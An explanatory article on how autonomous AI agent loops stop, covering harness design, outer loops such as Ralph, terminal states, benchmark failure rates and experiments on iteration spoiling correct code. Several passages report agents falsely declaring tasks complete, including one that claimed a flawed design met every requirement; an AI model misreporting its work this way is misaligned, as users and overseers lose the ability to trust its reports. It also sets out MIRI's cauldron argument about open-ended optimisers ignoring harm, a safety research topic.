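# Stopping conditions for autonomous AI agent loops, and the risks of running without them

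## What an agent loop is and what can end it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools. The model chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. This cycle is called the agent loop. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use it, and people also use it to triage bug reports or to summarise a team's messages every morning.

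An agent loop has no built-in end, so someone has to decide what counts as finished, how much time or money the agent may use, and who can stop it. An agent that stops too early leaves the work unfinished, but each unnecessary step costs money and can spoil a result that was already correct.

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) proposed that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He included the goal because it implies a stopping condition, which rules out infinite loops. Several of the best-known agent programs have had no stopping condition.

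### The basic loop

A large language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. It handles the text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. On its own the model cannot open a file or look up the weather, but it can write a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes how the software around the model, called the harness, finds the request in the reply, runs the matching function, and puts the result into the text of the next call. The harness also decides whether to call the model again, so any stopping rule that does not depend on the model has to be in the harness.

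Without permissions and error handling the whole thing fits in eight lines. This version simplifies the pseudocode that Ross (2026), in *The Agentic Loop*, gives:

```
history = [instructions, tool list, user's request]
repeat:
    reply = call_model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply                  # <-- the only exit
    for each tool call in reply:
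        add run_tool(tool call) to history
```

Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of producing another tool call. That message often answers the request, but it may also be a question. The program decides whether to stop by checking only for tool calls in the reply, without comparing the result with what the user wanted.

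Anthropic's Agent SDK is a kit for building programs on Claude Code's loop. In an example from its documentation page *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model's first reply requests a test run, which shows three failures. Its second requests the source file and the test file. Its third edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, so the loop ends.

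Anthropic counts four turns in this example, because its SDK counts each round trip between model and tools, plus the closing reply. Bolin would count one, because he defines a turn as everything from the user's message to the model's closing message, even if it takes hundreds of tool calls. Under Bolin's definition, which is more useful for discussing when agents stop, a turn ends when the model replies without requesting another tool call. Anyone who sets a cap on turns should still check how the product counts them. In this example, a maximum of two turns in Anthropic's SDK would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

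Long loops also run into a limit on text. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness sends the entire history every time. If each call adds one equal portion of text, call *n* carries *n* portions, and the first *n* calls carry *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. Ten calls send 55 portions and a hundred send 5,050. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows quadratically. The amount of computation grows more slowly, because the provider can reuse its earlier calculations for any unchanged text at the start.

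Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, counting input and output together. When the history nears that maximum, the harness compacts it, replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the summary, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with each request. An instruction about when to stop belongs in that file.

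### The outer loop

Every agent contains the eight-line loop. A person can add an outer loop that restarts the agent after it stops. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes the usual pattern in *The Coming Loop* (2026). A machine takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops, and a harness then decides whether the work should continue. If so, the harness may continue the same session with a new message, start a fresh one, or send the task to another machine. When the model reports that it is done, the report goes to more software instead of to a person who reviews the work, as it would with only the inner loop.

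The simplest outer loop is a single shell command. Geoffrey Huntley published it in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (2025), borrowing the name of a character from *The Simpsons*:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The colon is a shell command that does nothing and always succeeds, so the condition after `while` is always true. On each pass, the shell feeds the same prompt file to the coding agent. The agent runs its inner loop until it produces a reply without a tool call, and then the shell starts it again, which makes Ralph a keep-iterating loop.

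Each pass starts with an empty history, so all progress has to be saved in files. Huntley's prompt directs the agent to read the specifications and a prioritised to-do list named `fix_plan.md`, choose the most important item, and search the existing code before assuming that something is missing. The agent then writes the code, runs the tests for that part, updates the list and commits the change to git. Huntley insists on one item per pass, at least until a project is going well. His context window held about 170,000 tokens, and he found that results got worse as the agent used more of it.

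He built a programming language called CURSED this way, and he says it took a lot of attention. He watched the output for bad habits, adjusted the prompt to correct them, and often threw the to-do list away. Some mornings he woke to code that did not compile, and had to choose between resetting to an earlier version and writing new prompts to fix the current one. He would not use Ralph on an existing code base, but he expects it to do about 90% of the work on a new project.

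The command doesn't check whether the work is complete, so the shell starts another pass even if the to-do list is empty. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls that Huntley calls it "overbaking" when a Ralph is left running too long and produces oddities such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

### From AutoGPT to loop engineering

Agents built to run without an end are older than Ralph. On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, released Auto-GPT, which connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to tools and let it work through a task by itself. At about the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released BabyAGI. Its original instructions, reproduced in Konwinski's *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023), describe "an infinite loop" that takes the first task from a list, has the model complete it, stores the result, then creates new tasks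 and reorders the list. Because each result can lead to new tasks, the list may never run out. In *BabyAGI*, Nakajima told users to expect high charges if they ran the 140-line script continuously. The AutoGPT user guide advised against the program's continuous mode, which "may cause your AI to run forever", though the developers also supplied an option to limit the number of runs. In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni said that accidental bills were the most immediate risk.

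By December 2024, Anthropic's guide to agents, which Willison excerpts in *Building effective agents*, listed a maximum number of iterations as a common way to keep control. People still wrote their outer loops by hand, though. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, recalls that he and others tried Ralph mostly on personal projects, where getting stuck did little harm. Then the makers of coding agents built the loops into their products, and by June 2026 the practice was being called "loop engineering". Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying "I don't prompt Claude anymore" and "My job is to write loops", because he has loops running that do the prompting.

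Osmani thinks this may be the future of work with coding agents, but he calls himself sceptical and worries about token costs. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) rejects the idea that loops make prompting obsolete. He describes a loop as a prompt repeated with scaffolding around it. A person now has to write that scaffolding, which consists of a trigger, a goal, a way to verify the result, a stopping rule, and a memory outside the conversation.

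### What starts and stops each kind of loop

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met" and sorts them into four kinds.

| Kind | What starts it | What stops it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | The model judges that the task is complete, or that it needs more information | Add a "like" button to a page |
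| Goal-based | A person's prompt, with a stated goal | The agent reaches the goal, or the number of turns reaches a cap | Raise a web page's performance score to 90, in at most five tries |
| Time-based | A time interval | The work completes, or a person cancels | Every five minutes, check a proposed code change and fix what fails |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule, with no person present | Each task ends when it meets its goal; the routine runs until a person turns it off | Every hour, look for new bug reports and deal with them |

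A turn-based loop is only the inner loop. A person acts as the outer loop by checking the work and writing the next prompt. In a goal-based loop, which Claude Code offers through its `/goal` command, software checks the work instead and sends the agent back to continue until the goal is met or the run reaches its cap.

Some time-based loops have endings that their users didn't choose. Claude Code's `/loop` command runs on the user's own computer and stops if the machine is off, while Anthropic's cloud version, `/schedule`, keeps running after the user closes the laptop. Osmani, correcting his earlier figure of three days, says `/loop` loops also expire seven days after the user creates them, which matters to anyone relying on one to monitor a server.

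Macedo uses the word "loop" only for cases where the result of one run changes what the next run does. A scheduled job that summarizes each morning's messages doesn't qualify, because today's summary has no effect on tomorrow's. This distinction helps in choosing a stopping rule. An agent that keeps repairing the same proposed change needs a rule for when to give up, while the daily summary can run until nobody wants it.

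In a proactive loop, work on a single bug report ends with a fix or a rejection. The routine that looks for reports is an always-on agent, which events or timers trigger repeatedly, and it ends only when a person decides to retire it.

### Three ways to end

A loop can end in three ways, however it starts. The work may satisfy a completion condition, which states what must be true for the task to count as done. The loop may reach a hard limit on turns, time or money, which applies whatever the model produces. Or someone may interrupt it with a cancel command or Ctrl+C, or by switching off the machine.

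Anthropic's packaged version of Ralph, *Ralph Loop*, provides for all three. The user types a prompt, a maximum number of iterations (ten in the company's example), and a "completion promise" such as the word DONE. Each time the agent tries to finish, a script catches the exit and feeds the prompt in again. The cycle ends when the model outputs the promised word, when it reaches the maximum number of iterations, or when the user types `/cancel-ralph`. The completion condition is weak because the script only checks for a word that the model itself writes. Dex thinks the plugin misses the point of Ralph, which for him was to split work into small pieces, each with its own context window, rather than to run forever.

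Huntley's one-line command can end only in the third way. In August 2025, Dex set a Ralph loop to bring some untidy interface code into line with a written standard. Six hours later he checked on it, found the agent reporting that it had finished, and stopped the loop himself. His colleagues mostly liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other changes to the code and they never merged it. He now runs such loops once a night and merges one small improvement at a time.

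The three endings provide different evidence about the work. A passing test suite, when used as the completion condition, is some evidence that the task is done. A spent budget shows only that the budget ran out, and the work may be complete, half finished or broken. A well-built harness therefore records how the loop ended as a named outcome, or terminal state. Macedo lists success, a clean "nothing to do", blocked, stalled and exhausted, and he holds that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success. He found that 74% of the fifty loops in the Loop Library, a public collection, named their terminal states.

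Anthropic's SDK returns a different label when an agent succeeds, reaches its turn cap, reaches its spending cap, or is cut short by an API failure or cancelled request. It includes the agent's final text only with the success label, so a program that doesn't check the label may try to read an answer that doesn't exist. Neither cap applies unless the developer sets it. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks, but notes that a request like "improve this codebase" can run for a long time without a cap, and recommends setting a budget by default for agents in production.

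## Why agents run on, and why they also stop too early

Without a cap, an agent loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool. The agent may keep working after the task is done or has become hopeless, or it may announce success before the work is finished. Measures against one error tend to make the other more common.

### Continuing is the default

The harness continues by default and stops only when a stopping condition is met. Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and the tests pass. If the model's next reply summarises the fix but also includes a request to read one more file, the harness reads the file and calls the model again. Each extra call can produce another tool request.

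Some harnesses require an explicit signal instead. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional engineering software. A run ends when the agent declares DONE or FAIL, or when it reaches a limit on model calls or time. An agent that has built a correct part but never sends either signal will go on until it hits a limit.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) documents this behaviour in embodied agents, which move through an environment and handle objects in it. Some models reached the goal but never reported it, and kept issuing navigation commands until their budget ran out. Across ten models, agents that closed a run correctly usually did so almost immediately, 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal. An agent that doesn't report success soon after reaching the goal may therefore never report it.

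### The end of a turn is a prediction

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, including one that marks the end of the reply. An ordinary agent's turn ends when a closing message is a likely enough continuation of the history. No separate component checks whether the task is complete.

Training affects that likelihood. Developers train models on examples of finished conversations and reward runs whose results pass a check, so when a model tends to stop depends on the examples and rewards they chose. Prompts also affect it. Anthropic's sample prompt for an hourly bug-report routine includes the words "don't stop until every report found this run is triaged". An instruction like this makes a closing message less likely at every step, including the one where the agent should stop.

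A simplified calculation shows the trade-off between stopping too early and running on. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and at each step the model has a 2% chance of wrongly ending its turn. It completes all 50 with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so it stops early in 64% of runs. Once the task is done, suppose the model has a 90% chance of ending its turn at each step, so it takes about 0.1 unnecessary steps on average. If a persistence instruction cuts the chance of a wrong ending to 0.2% per step, but also cuts the chance of a right ending to 30%, early stops fall to about 10% of runs and the average number of unnecessary steps rises to 2.3. In practice the probabilities change with what happened earlier in the run, but the calculation shows why long tasks often end early even when the model is right at almost every step.

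The history can also keep an agent working on a task when it is making no progress. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, includes a run in which the open model Qwen3.5 made 38 identical swipes in a row. One plausible explanation is that each swipe added to the history made the model more likely to swipe again.

Repetition can also come from a bad plan. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared three coding tools on 500 software issues, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two were agents, and the third, Agentless, took each issue through fixed stages, so it had no open-ended loop to get stuck in. Agentless solved 50.8% of the issues, against 53.0% and 49.0% for the agents. It tended to fail early, often by looking for the fault in the wrong place, while the agents more often got stuck in repetitive loops during the repair.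 The most common cause of failure was flawed reasoning that led an agent to persist with a flawed plan.

Liu and colleagues then added a second agent to review the first one's strategy, and the pair solved 24 of 108 issues that the first agent had failed to solve alone. The first agent might have solved some of those 24 on a second attempt without a reviewer. Still, the result fits their diagnosis, because an agent following a bad plan has little in its own history that would lead it to a different one.

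### Requests that always produce more work

A model has to return something for every prompt. If an outer loop sends "look for improvements", the most natural continuation is an improvement. The model can answer that it found nothing, but the wording makes that answer less likely, and a loop built to keep iterating may treat it as another attempt to stop and resend the prompt. With Huntley's Ralph prompt, the model had to pick the most important remaining item on every pass, and there is always one to pick, even when none of the items matters.

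Suppose a reviewing model reports a problem in 20% of its reviews of correct work. Ten reviews of such work will then produce two unnecessary changes on average, with an 89% chance of at least one.

Gao and colleagues gave agents a tool for viewing images, including renderings of their own designs, and compared results with the tool on and off. On tasks without a reference drawing, turning the tool on lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 48.1 to 41.5 and Kimi K3's from 31.5 to 26.5, but raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 33.3 to 36.6. The researchers observe that agents cannot confirm from a rendered view that depths and angles are exact, and that seeing one can lead them to make unnecessary revisions.

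An agent may run on because its goal gives it no point at which to stop. If it is told to "make the page better" and raises the page's score from 70 to 75, the instruction still applies to the new version. Only a version that nobody could improve would satisfy it, and an agent has no general way to recognise one. "Clean up this code" and "keep looking for bugs" have the same defect. A goal such as "the page scores at least 90" avoids it, because the page either meets that goal or doesn't.

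*EngiWorld* includes goals of this kind, such as reducing the mass of a part. To score them, Gao and colleagues had to decide what would earn full marks. A design that breaks any engineering constraint gets zero, and the rest get a quality score between 0 and 1. Only 9 of the 231 runs on these tasks earned full marks. An agent told only to make the part lighter would have no such maximum to aim for.

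### Exchanges between agents

Two agents can keep each other running even if each one stops correctly. Agent A writes a reply without a tool call, so its turn ends. The harness delivers the reply to agent B as a new prompt. B's answer ends its own turn and starts another for A. Neither loop has a condition for ending the conversation, so the agents can keep thanking each other until the budget runs out.

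*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) gives an example of an agent that keeps answering "Continue". Another exchange between two agents lasted nine days.

An exchange needs a stopping rule that covers it as a whole. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in computer services that needed such a rule. A model labels each component as the origin of the fault, a symptom of it, or healthy. Whenever a label changes, the system re-examines the neighbouring components, and their new labels may send it back to the first one. To break this cycle, ordinary code counts how often a component's label has flipped and, beyond a threshold, sets the label to "defer". The investigation ends when no component is waiting for examination or the system has used up its step budget.

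### The cauldron argument

An older argument from AI safety research gives a different reason for running on: more work may be the best choice an agent can make, given its goal. Soares (2017), then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented it in a talk at Google, published as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example comes from the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom won't stop. Soares imagines the broom as a program. His argument rests on five premises:

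1. The score depends only on the result. It is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.
2. The program chooses the action with the highest expected score. Since the score can only be 1 or 0, the expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full.
3. The program is never completely certain. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.
4. Some available action would raise the probability, if only by a little.
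5. Actions cost nothing.

So another action always scores higher than stopping. Suppose the program estimates the probability of success at 99.9%, and each further check would find and repair half of the remaining failures. The first check raises the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9995, the second adds 0.00025, and the third adds 0.000125. All the gains together come to only 0.001, but each is greater than zero, so the program keeps checking.

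The broom's modest-looking goal becomes open-ended because the program maximises a probability that never quite reaches 1. This happens even though, as Soares points out, the broom doesn't get a point for every bucket and its score can never exceed 1. His argument doesn't require a perfect maximiser. A program that searches for as long as it can and takes a relatively good action will behave the same way, provided the search keeps finding actions that help a little.

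### Costs

The conclusion changes if actions have a price. Suppose that filling the cauldron is worth $1,000 and each check costs 10 cents:

| Check | Chance of failure afterwards | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05% | 50 cents |
| Second | 0.025% | 25 cents |
| Third | 0.0125% | 12.5 cents |
| Fourth | 0.00625% | 6.25 cents |

The program should stop after the third check, because the fourth costs more than it is worth.

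This works only if the program's score includes the cost of checking. If the score depends only on the water and the bill goes to the user, the cost has no effect on what the program does. The program must also lower its estimate of what another check is worth as checks become less useful. If checking never reduces its doubt, and it therefore values every further check at 50 cents, it will keep paying 10 cents for another one indefinitely.

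The broom ignores harm as well as money. Soares writes out a fuller version of Mickey's preferences, in which a flooded workshop counts as −10 and a death as −1,000,000. Suppose another bucket would add 0.0005 to the probability that the cauldron is full, but carries a one in 10,000 chance of a flood. The flood risk lowers the expected score by 0.001, twice what the bucket adds, so a program that counted floods would stop pouring. The difficulty is that his list ends with "and a whole lot more", and nobody knows how to write all of it down.

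### Whether the argument applies to language models

The cauldron argument is a weak description of language-model agents. They are not explicit maximisers, because the agent loop has no step that calculates an expected score for each possible action and picks the highest. Today's strongest agents also usually fail by stopping too early, as the failure counts below show, whereas a capable maximiser would always find a reason for another check if acting carried no penalty.

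Training could still push a model in the same direction. If developers reward only the final result and don't penalize extra steps, runs with one more check will get more reward on average whenever checking helps. The model could learn to check again out of habit, without calculating whether it should.

The argument applies better to some outer loops than to the models inside them. Huntley's one-line loop doesn't compare the cost of another pass with the likely gain, so it keeps running as if another pass were always worthwhile.

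### Where "good enough" fails

The obvious remedy is to aim for enough instead of the maximum, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A satisficing broom with a threshold of 99% would stop at 99.9%, even if more checks took no effort. A completion condition works the same way in an agent loop, by setting a standard beyond which further improvement doesn't count.

The broom can stop only if its estimate that the job is done can reach the threshold. Suppose its only sensor has a flaw that leaves a 2% chance of error however often the broom reads it. The estimate can never rise above 98%, so with a threshold of 99% the broom will never stop. An overconfident broom can stop too early. If its estimate jumps to 99.5% after one bucket, when the true probability is 60%, it stops at once, even though there is a 40% chance that the job is unfinished.

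Satisficing also doesn't limit how an agent reaches its threshold. A plan that enlists a hundred brooms and reaches 99.99% passes a 99% threshold just as a one-broom plan does, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the smaller plan. People want a system that doesn't "try too hard". MIRI calls the problem of stating this formally "mild optimization", and listed it in 2017 as an open research problem.

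Other goals don't stay satisfied. If Mickey wants the cauldron to stay full, the broom will have to add water each time evaporation takes the level below the threshold.

Finally, Soares warns that a system with a limited overall goal may still contain subprocesses that maximise something of their own. This can easily happen in a coding loop. If the reviewer has instructions to find as many defects as possible, and the loop ends only when the reviewer finds none, the reviewer's open-ended goal will keep the main task from finishing.

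### Stopping too early

Many people who use coding agents are more familiar with agents that quit before the work is done. Anthropic presents its `/goal` command as a remedy. Without stated success criteria, Claude has to decide for itself what is "good enough" and may stop early. The command has a second model make that decision.

A keep-iterating loop therefore prevents agents from ending a run on their own, which they do too readily. It also prevents an agent that has finished from stopping until its work passes the evaluator.

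Some early stops are easier to fix with another iteration than others. In one *iOSWorld* run, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to book a ride. It reported the fare and arrival time correctly, but stopped after 8 of its 50 permitted steps without pressing the final "Request" button. Prompting it to check whether the booking existed would probably have fixed this.

*EngiWorld* describes harder cases. One agent cut a microfluidic channel, a tiny passage for liquid, from the wrong face of the part. Another gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the circuit board, but wrote in its final report that the design met every requirement. Sending these agents back with the same prompt might not help, because they would need a measurement that exposed the mistake.

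An agent that stops early may have made no progress at all. For each of the ten models in *Done, But Not Sure*, between 65% and 88% of the false success reports came when the agent had not moved closer to its target or changed any object that mattered to the task.

### How researchers define the two errors

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give formal definitions for use in a program that diagnoses failed runs. They call running on a "termination miss". In simplified notation:

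```
termination miss:
    the run contains a final-output step f,
    the set P of agent steps after f is not empty,
    and continued(f, P) is true

premature termination:
    goalMet(last output, required end conditions) is false
```

`continued` records whether the agent went on reasoning or calling tools after it gave its final answer, and `goalMet` records whether the last output satisfies the end conditions in the instructions. A language model can judge both.

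The definition of a termination miss covers only agents that have already answered. Swiping at a phone screen forever without answering counts instead as a "step loop", in which one group of steps repeats the group before it without progress. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small language models on command-line tasks, uses a broader category, "unaware of termination", for agents that continue after they have succeeded or after success has become hopeless.

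The formula for premature termination also has a gap, because it doesn't specify who ended the run. Read literally, it includes an agent that was working well when it hit a hard limit. The accompanying description is a better guide because it covers only cases where the agent itself stops too soon.

Failures are hard to sort into these categories. Bi and colleagues took successful runs, inserted known errors, and tested whether GPT-5.1 could name the type of error in each. The model alone got 18% to 19% right, and their own program, using the same model, got about 45%. Percentages based on a model's labels are therefore less reliable than counts of how runs ended, which a harness can record directly.

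### How often each error occurs

In 2025, agents appeared to run on more often than they stopped too early. Cemri and colleagues worked with six expert annotators to examine seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Of the failures they labelled, 12.4% were cases where agents did not recognise that they should stop, and 6.2% were cases where they stopped too early. Another 15.7% were repeated steps.

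Repetition alone is a poor sign of failure, though. Jha and colleagues applied the same categories to agents that diagnose computer faults, and found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. *iOSWorld* tested a rule that flagged three or more nearly identical actions in a row, but among the strongest models it also flagged harmless scrolling.

Benchmarks from 2026 mostly count how failed runs end, and the results depend heavily on the model. In *WorldBench* (2026), which tests agents in several languages, weaker models hit the iteration limit more often. Hitting the limit accounted for 43% of failures for the small model EuroLLM-9B. Stronger models more often finished with a wrong output.

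*DevicesWorld* (2026) gives the clearest comparison. Its tasks require an agent to work across phones, computers and smart-home devices, with at most 50 steps per task. Four of the five systems run a model directly, and UFO³ is a framework built on GPT-5.5. A failed run either ended in a false completion or exhausted its budget, so the published rates account for every run:

| System | Success | False completion | Budget exhausted |
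|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 66.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0% | 54.5% | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 35.0% |
| UFO³ | 12.5% | 49.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 34.5% | 56.0% |

The success rates were almost the same, but the models failed in very different ways. GPT-5.5 wrongly reported success in two-thirds of all its runs, while Qwen3.7-Plus used up its budget in more than half. Qwen3.7-Plus also took the most steps on average and had the lowest success rate, so persistence by itself didn't help.

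The strongest models in *EngiWorld*, published in October 2026, lean even further towards stopping early. Gao and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's ended when the model declared the task complete, compared with 40% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. These percentages cover only failed runs, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score of the seven models tested.

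An agent may exhaust its budget because it never finished the task, not because it kept working after it succeeded. In *DevicesWorld*, 44.6% of the runs that exhausted their budget had failed to find information the task required, 34.9% couldn't complete an operation on the target device, and 20.5% never recovered from an explicit error. Many of these agents may have been stuck, while others may only have been slow. The same job takes far more model calls with a mouse and screen than with typed commands, and in *EngiWorld* the call limit ended 55% of the failed runs that used a mouse and screen, compared with 36% of those that used typed commands.

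A harness that records how each run ended will flag a run that exhausted its budget, but if the agent wrongly reports that it finished, the harness will record a success unless something other than the agent checks the work.

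## When another iteration helps and when it spoils a correct result

If an agent stops with the work unfinished, the obvious remedy is another iteration. This may repair work that is wrong, but if the work is already correct, another iteration can only leave it correct or make it wrong, which is called a regression. Whether to iterate depends on how likely the work is to be correct already, and on how often iterations cause repairs and regressions.

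### How much iteration can gain

Iteration helps most clearly in loops that test every attempt and send back only the failures. *ATLAS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that recovers usable code from a compiled program when the source is unavailable. The system translates machine code into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers can turn back into a working program. One agent writes a draft. A second reads the compiler's error messages and proposes specific repairs, and a third applies them and reruns the compiler and any available tests. The cycle ends when the code passes its checks or after five repair rounds.

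On a public benchmark, 56.9% of first drafts passed all their tests, and 94.5% passed after five rounds. The researchers also tried six and seven rounds. The last column below shows each round's gain as a share of the failures that remained before it.

| Repair round | Outputs that pass all tests | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 56.9% | |
| 1 | 78.4% | 50% |
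| 2 | 88.1% | 45% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 32% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 17% |
| 5 | 94.5% | 18% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 5% |
| 7 | 95.0% | 4% |

The first round removed half of the failures and the seventh removed hardly any. Early rounds probably fix the easy faults, leaving later rounds with those that several attempts have failed to fix. The result also depends on the model: these figures are for Gemini 3, and when Zhu and colleagues ran the same system on GPT-4o, only 37.9% of outputs passed.

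Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, found a similar levelling-off inside the agent loop itself. They ran coding agents on software tasks with caps of between 5 and 300 steps, counting each executed command as a step. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Cap on steps | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7 | 38.7 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
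| 20 | 30.1 | 45.5 | 27.5 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
| 40 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 38.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| 100 | 41.7 | 47.1 | 39.8 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
| 150 or more | 41.7 | 47.1 | 39.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 |

Most of the gain came in the first 40 steps, and GPT-5 solved nothing more after that. Li and colleagues think that extra steps mainly help agents that had too little time to explore. An agent that has settled on a wrong diagnosis tends to use them for repeated searches and trial-and-error edits.

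Later steps also use more tokens for each additional task solved. Raising Qwen3-Coder's cap from 20 to 40 steps used about 2.7 million tokens per additional task, and raising it from 40 to 100 used about 15 million. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may level off at a different point.

Neither study provides much evidence of how further iterations affect correct results. ATLAS stops repairing code once it passes, and a higher cap makes no difference to an agent that has already stopped. Measuring the effect of further iterations requires sending correct results back.

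### What happens when an agent has to keep revising

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, revise each of 30 small, faulty Python functions three times in a row, even if an earlier revision had already fixed it.

Before each revision, the model received one of six kinds of evidence. One was a trace, which gives the number of tests passed and details of up to three failures. The other five were a bare pass or fail, outdated versions of both, a deliberately false pass or fail, and no test result. Five random seeds for each combination produced 900 trajectories of three revisions each. The model received results from only one set of tests, and the researchers counted a function as correct only if it also passed two sets that were hidden from the model.

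With a current trace before every revision, the results were:

| | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at this point | 82.0% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Correct at this point or earlier | 82.0% | 84.7% | 85.3% |

By the third revision, 16% of the trajectories had produced a correct function and then replaced it with an incorrect one. The loop appeared to improve when judged by whether it ever found the answer, but a user who received only the latest version would have done better to stop after the first revision.

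Further revisions were harmful in only some conditions. With a bare pass or fail, correctness stayed at 70.0% and then rose to 72.0%. With no test result, it stayed at 68.7% and then rose to 70.7%. The current traces produced the best first revision but the largest loss afterwards, and by the third revision correctness was slightly lower than in either of these conditions.

Gao, Yang and Yang don't claim that an ordinary agent would regress. Such an agent may decide that its code needs no more work, whereas a keep-iterating loop overrides that decision, so their result applies more directly to the loop.

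### How an old error report brings back a bug

The forced revisions can't show which evidence causes regressions, because the evidence also affects which functions the model gets right to begin with. If traces help the model solve harder functions, and harder functions are easier to break, traces would appear to cause regressions even if they didn't.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which every condition started from the same code. They had both a wrong and a correct version of 27 of the 30 functions. They gave the model fixed copies of each version with different evidence and asked for a single revision. The prompt allowed the model to return the code unchanged. With five seeds per function, each condition had 135 revisions. The researchers repeated everything with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

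| Evidence | 7B: wrong code repaired | 7B: correct code spoiled | 14B: wrong code repaired | 14B: correct code spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| Current trace | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| No test result | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Outdated trace | not tested | 12 | not tested | 34 |

The 14B model received 135 correct functions, each with an outdated trace from the wrong version of that function. It spoiled 34 of them, compared with 4 when the traces were current.

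One function encrypts text by shifting each letter along the alphabet. The correct version shifts letters by 4 places, and the faulty version shifted them by 12. When the 7B model received the correct code with the old trace, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the trace were accurate, but the failures came from the faulty version. The 14B model didn't make this mistake, but it spoiled other functions in the same condition, across 12 of the 27 tasks.

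This can happen in a working loop if the harness reuses a saved test result, or if a summary of the history includes the failure but omits the fix. The safest practice is to rerun the tests on the exact version the agent is about to revise and discard any report from another version.

Some of the damage came from giving the model any text to react to. The 14B model spoiled 17 correct functions after reading neutral text that was unrelated to the task and as long as the report it replaced. It edited 78% of the correct functions in that condition, compared with 47% when it had a current trace. Most of those edits did no harm, but each could have introduced a mistake.

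The harness caused the five regressions recorded when the 7B model was given correct functions and a current trace. In all five cases, the model correctly left the code alone and replied only "STATUS: DONE", but the harness treated the reply as a broken patch. A harness should accept "no change" as a valid answer.

The evidence for the outdated-trace effect is reasonably good for a small study. The difference between 34 and 4 amounts to about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 37. It was the only one of the study's twelve main comparisons to remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

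### The break-even point

These counts lead to a simple rule for deciding whether to iterate. Let *q* be the probability that the work is correct now, *a* the repair rate (the chance that an iteration fixes wrong work), and *b* the spoiling rate (the chance that it breaks correct work). The probability that the work is wrong and the iteration fixes it is (1 − *q*)*a*. The probability that the work is correct and the iteration breaks it is *qb*. Therefore:

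```
change in probability of being correct = (1 − q)a − qb

another iteration lowers it when   qb > (1 − q)a
which is the same as               q > a / (a + b)
```

For the 14B model with a current trace, *a* is 120/135 and *b* is 4/135, so the break-even point is 120/124, or about 97%. With the neutral text, *a* is 119/135 and *b* is 17/135, and the break-even point falls to 119/136, or 87.5%.

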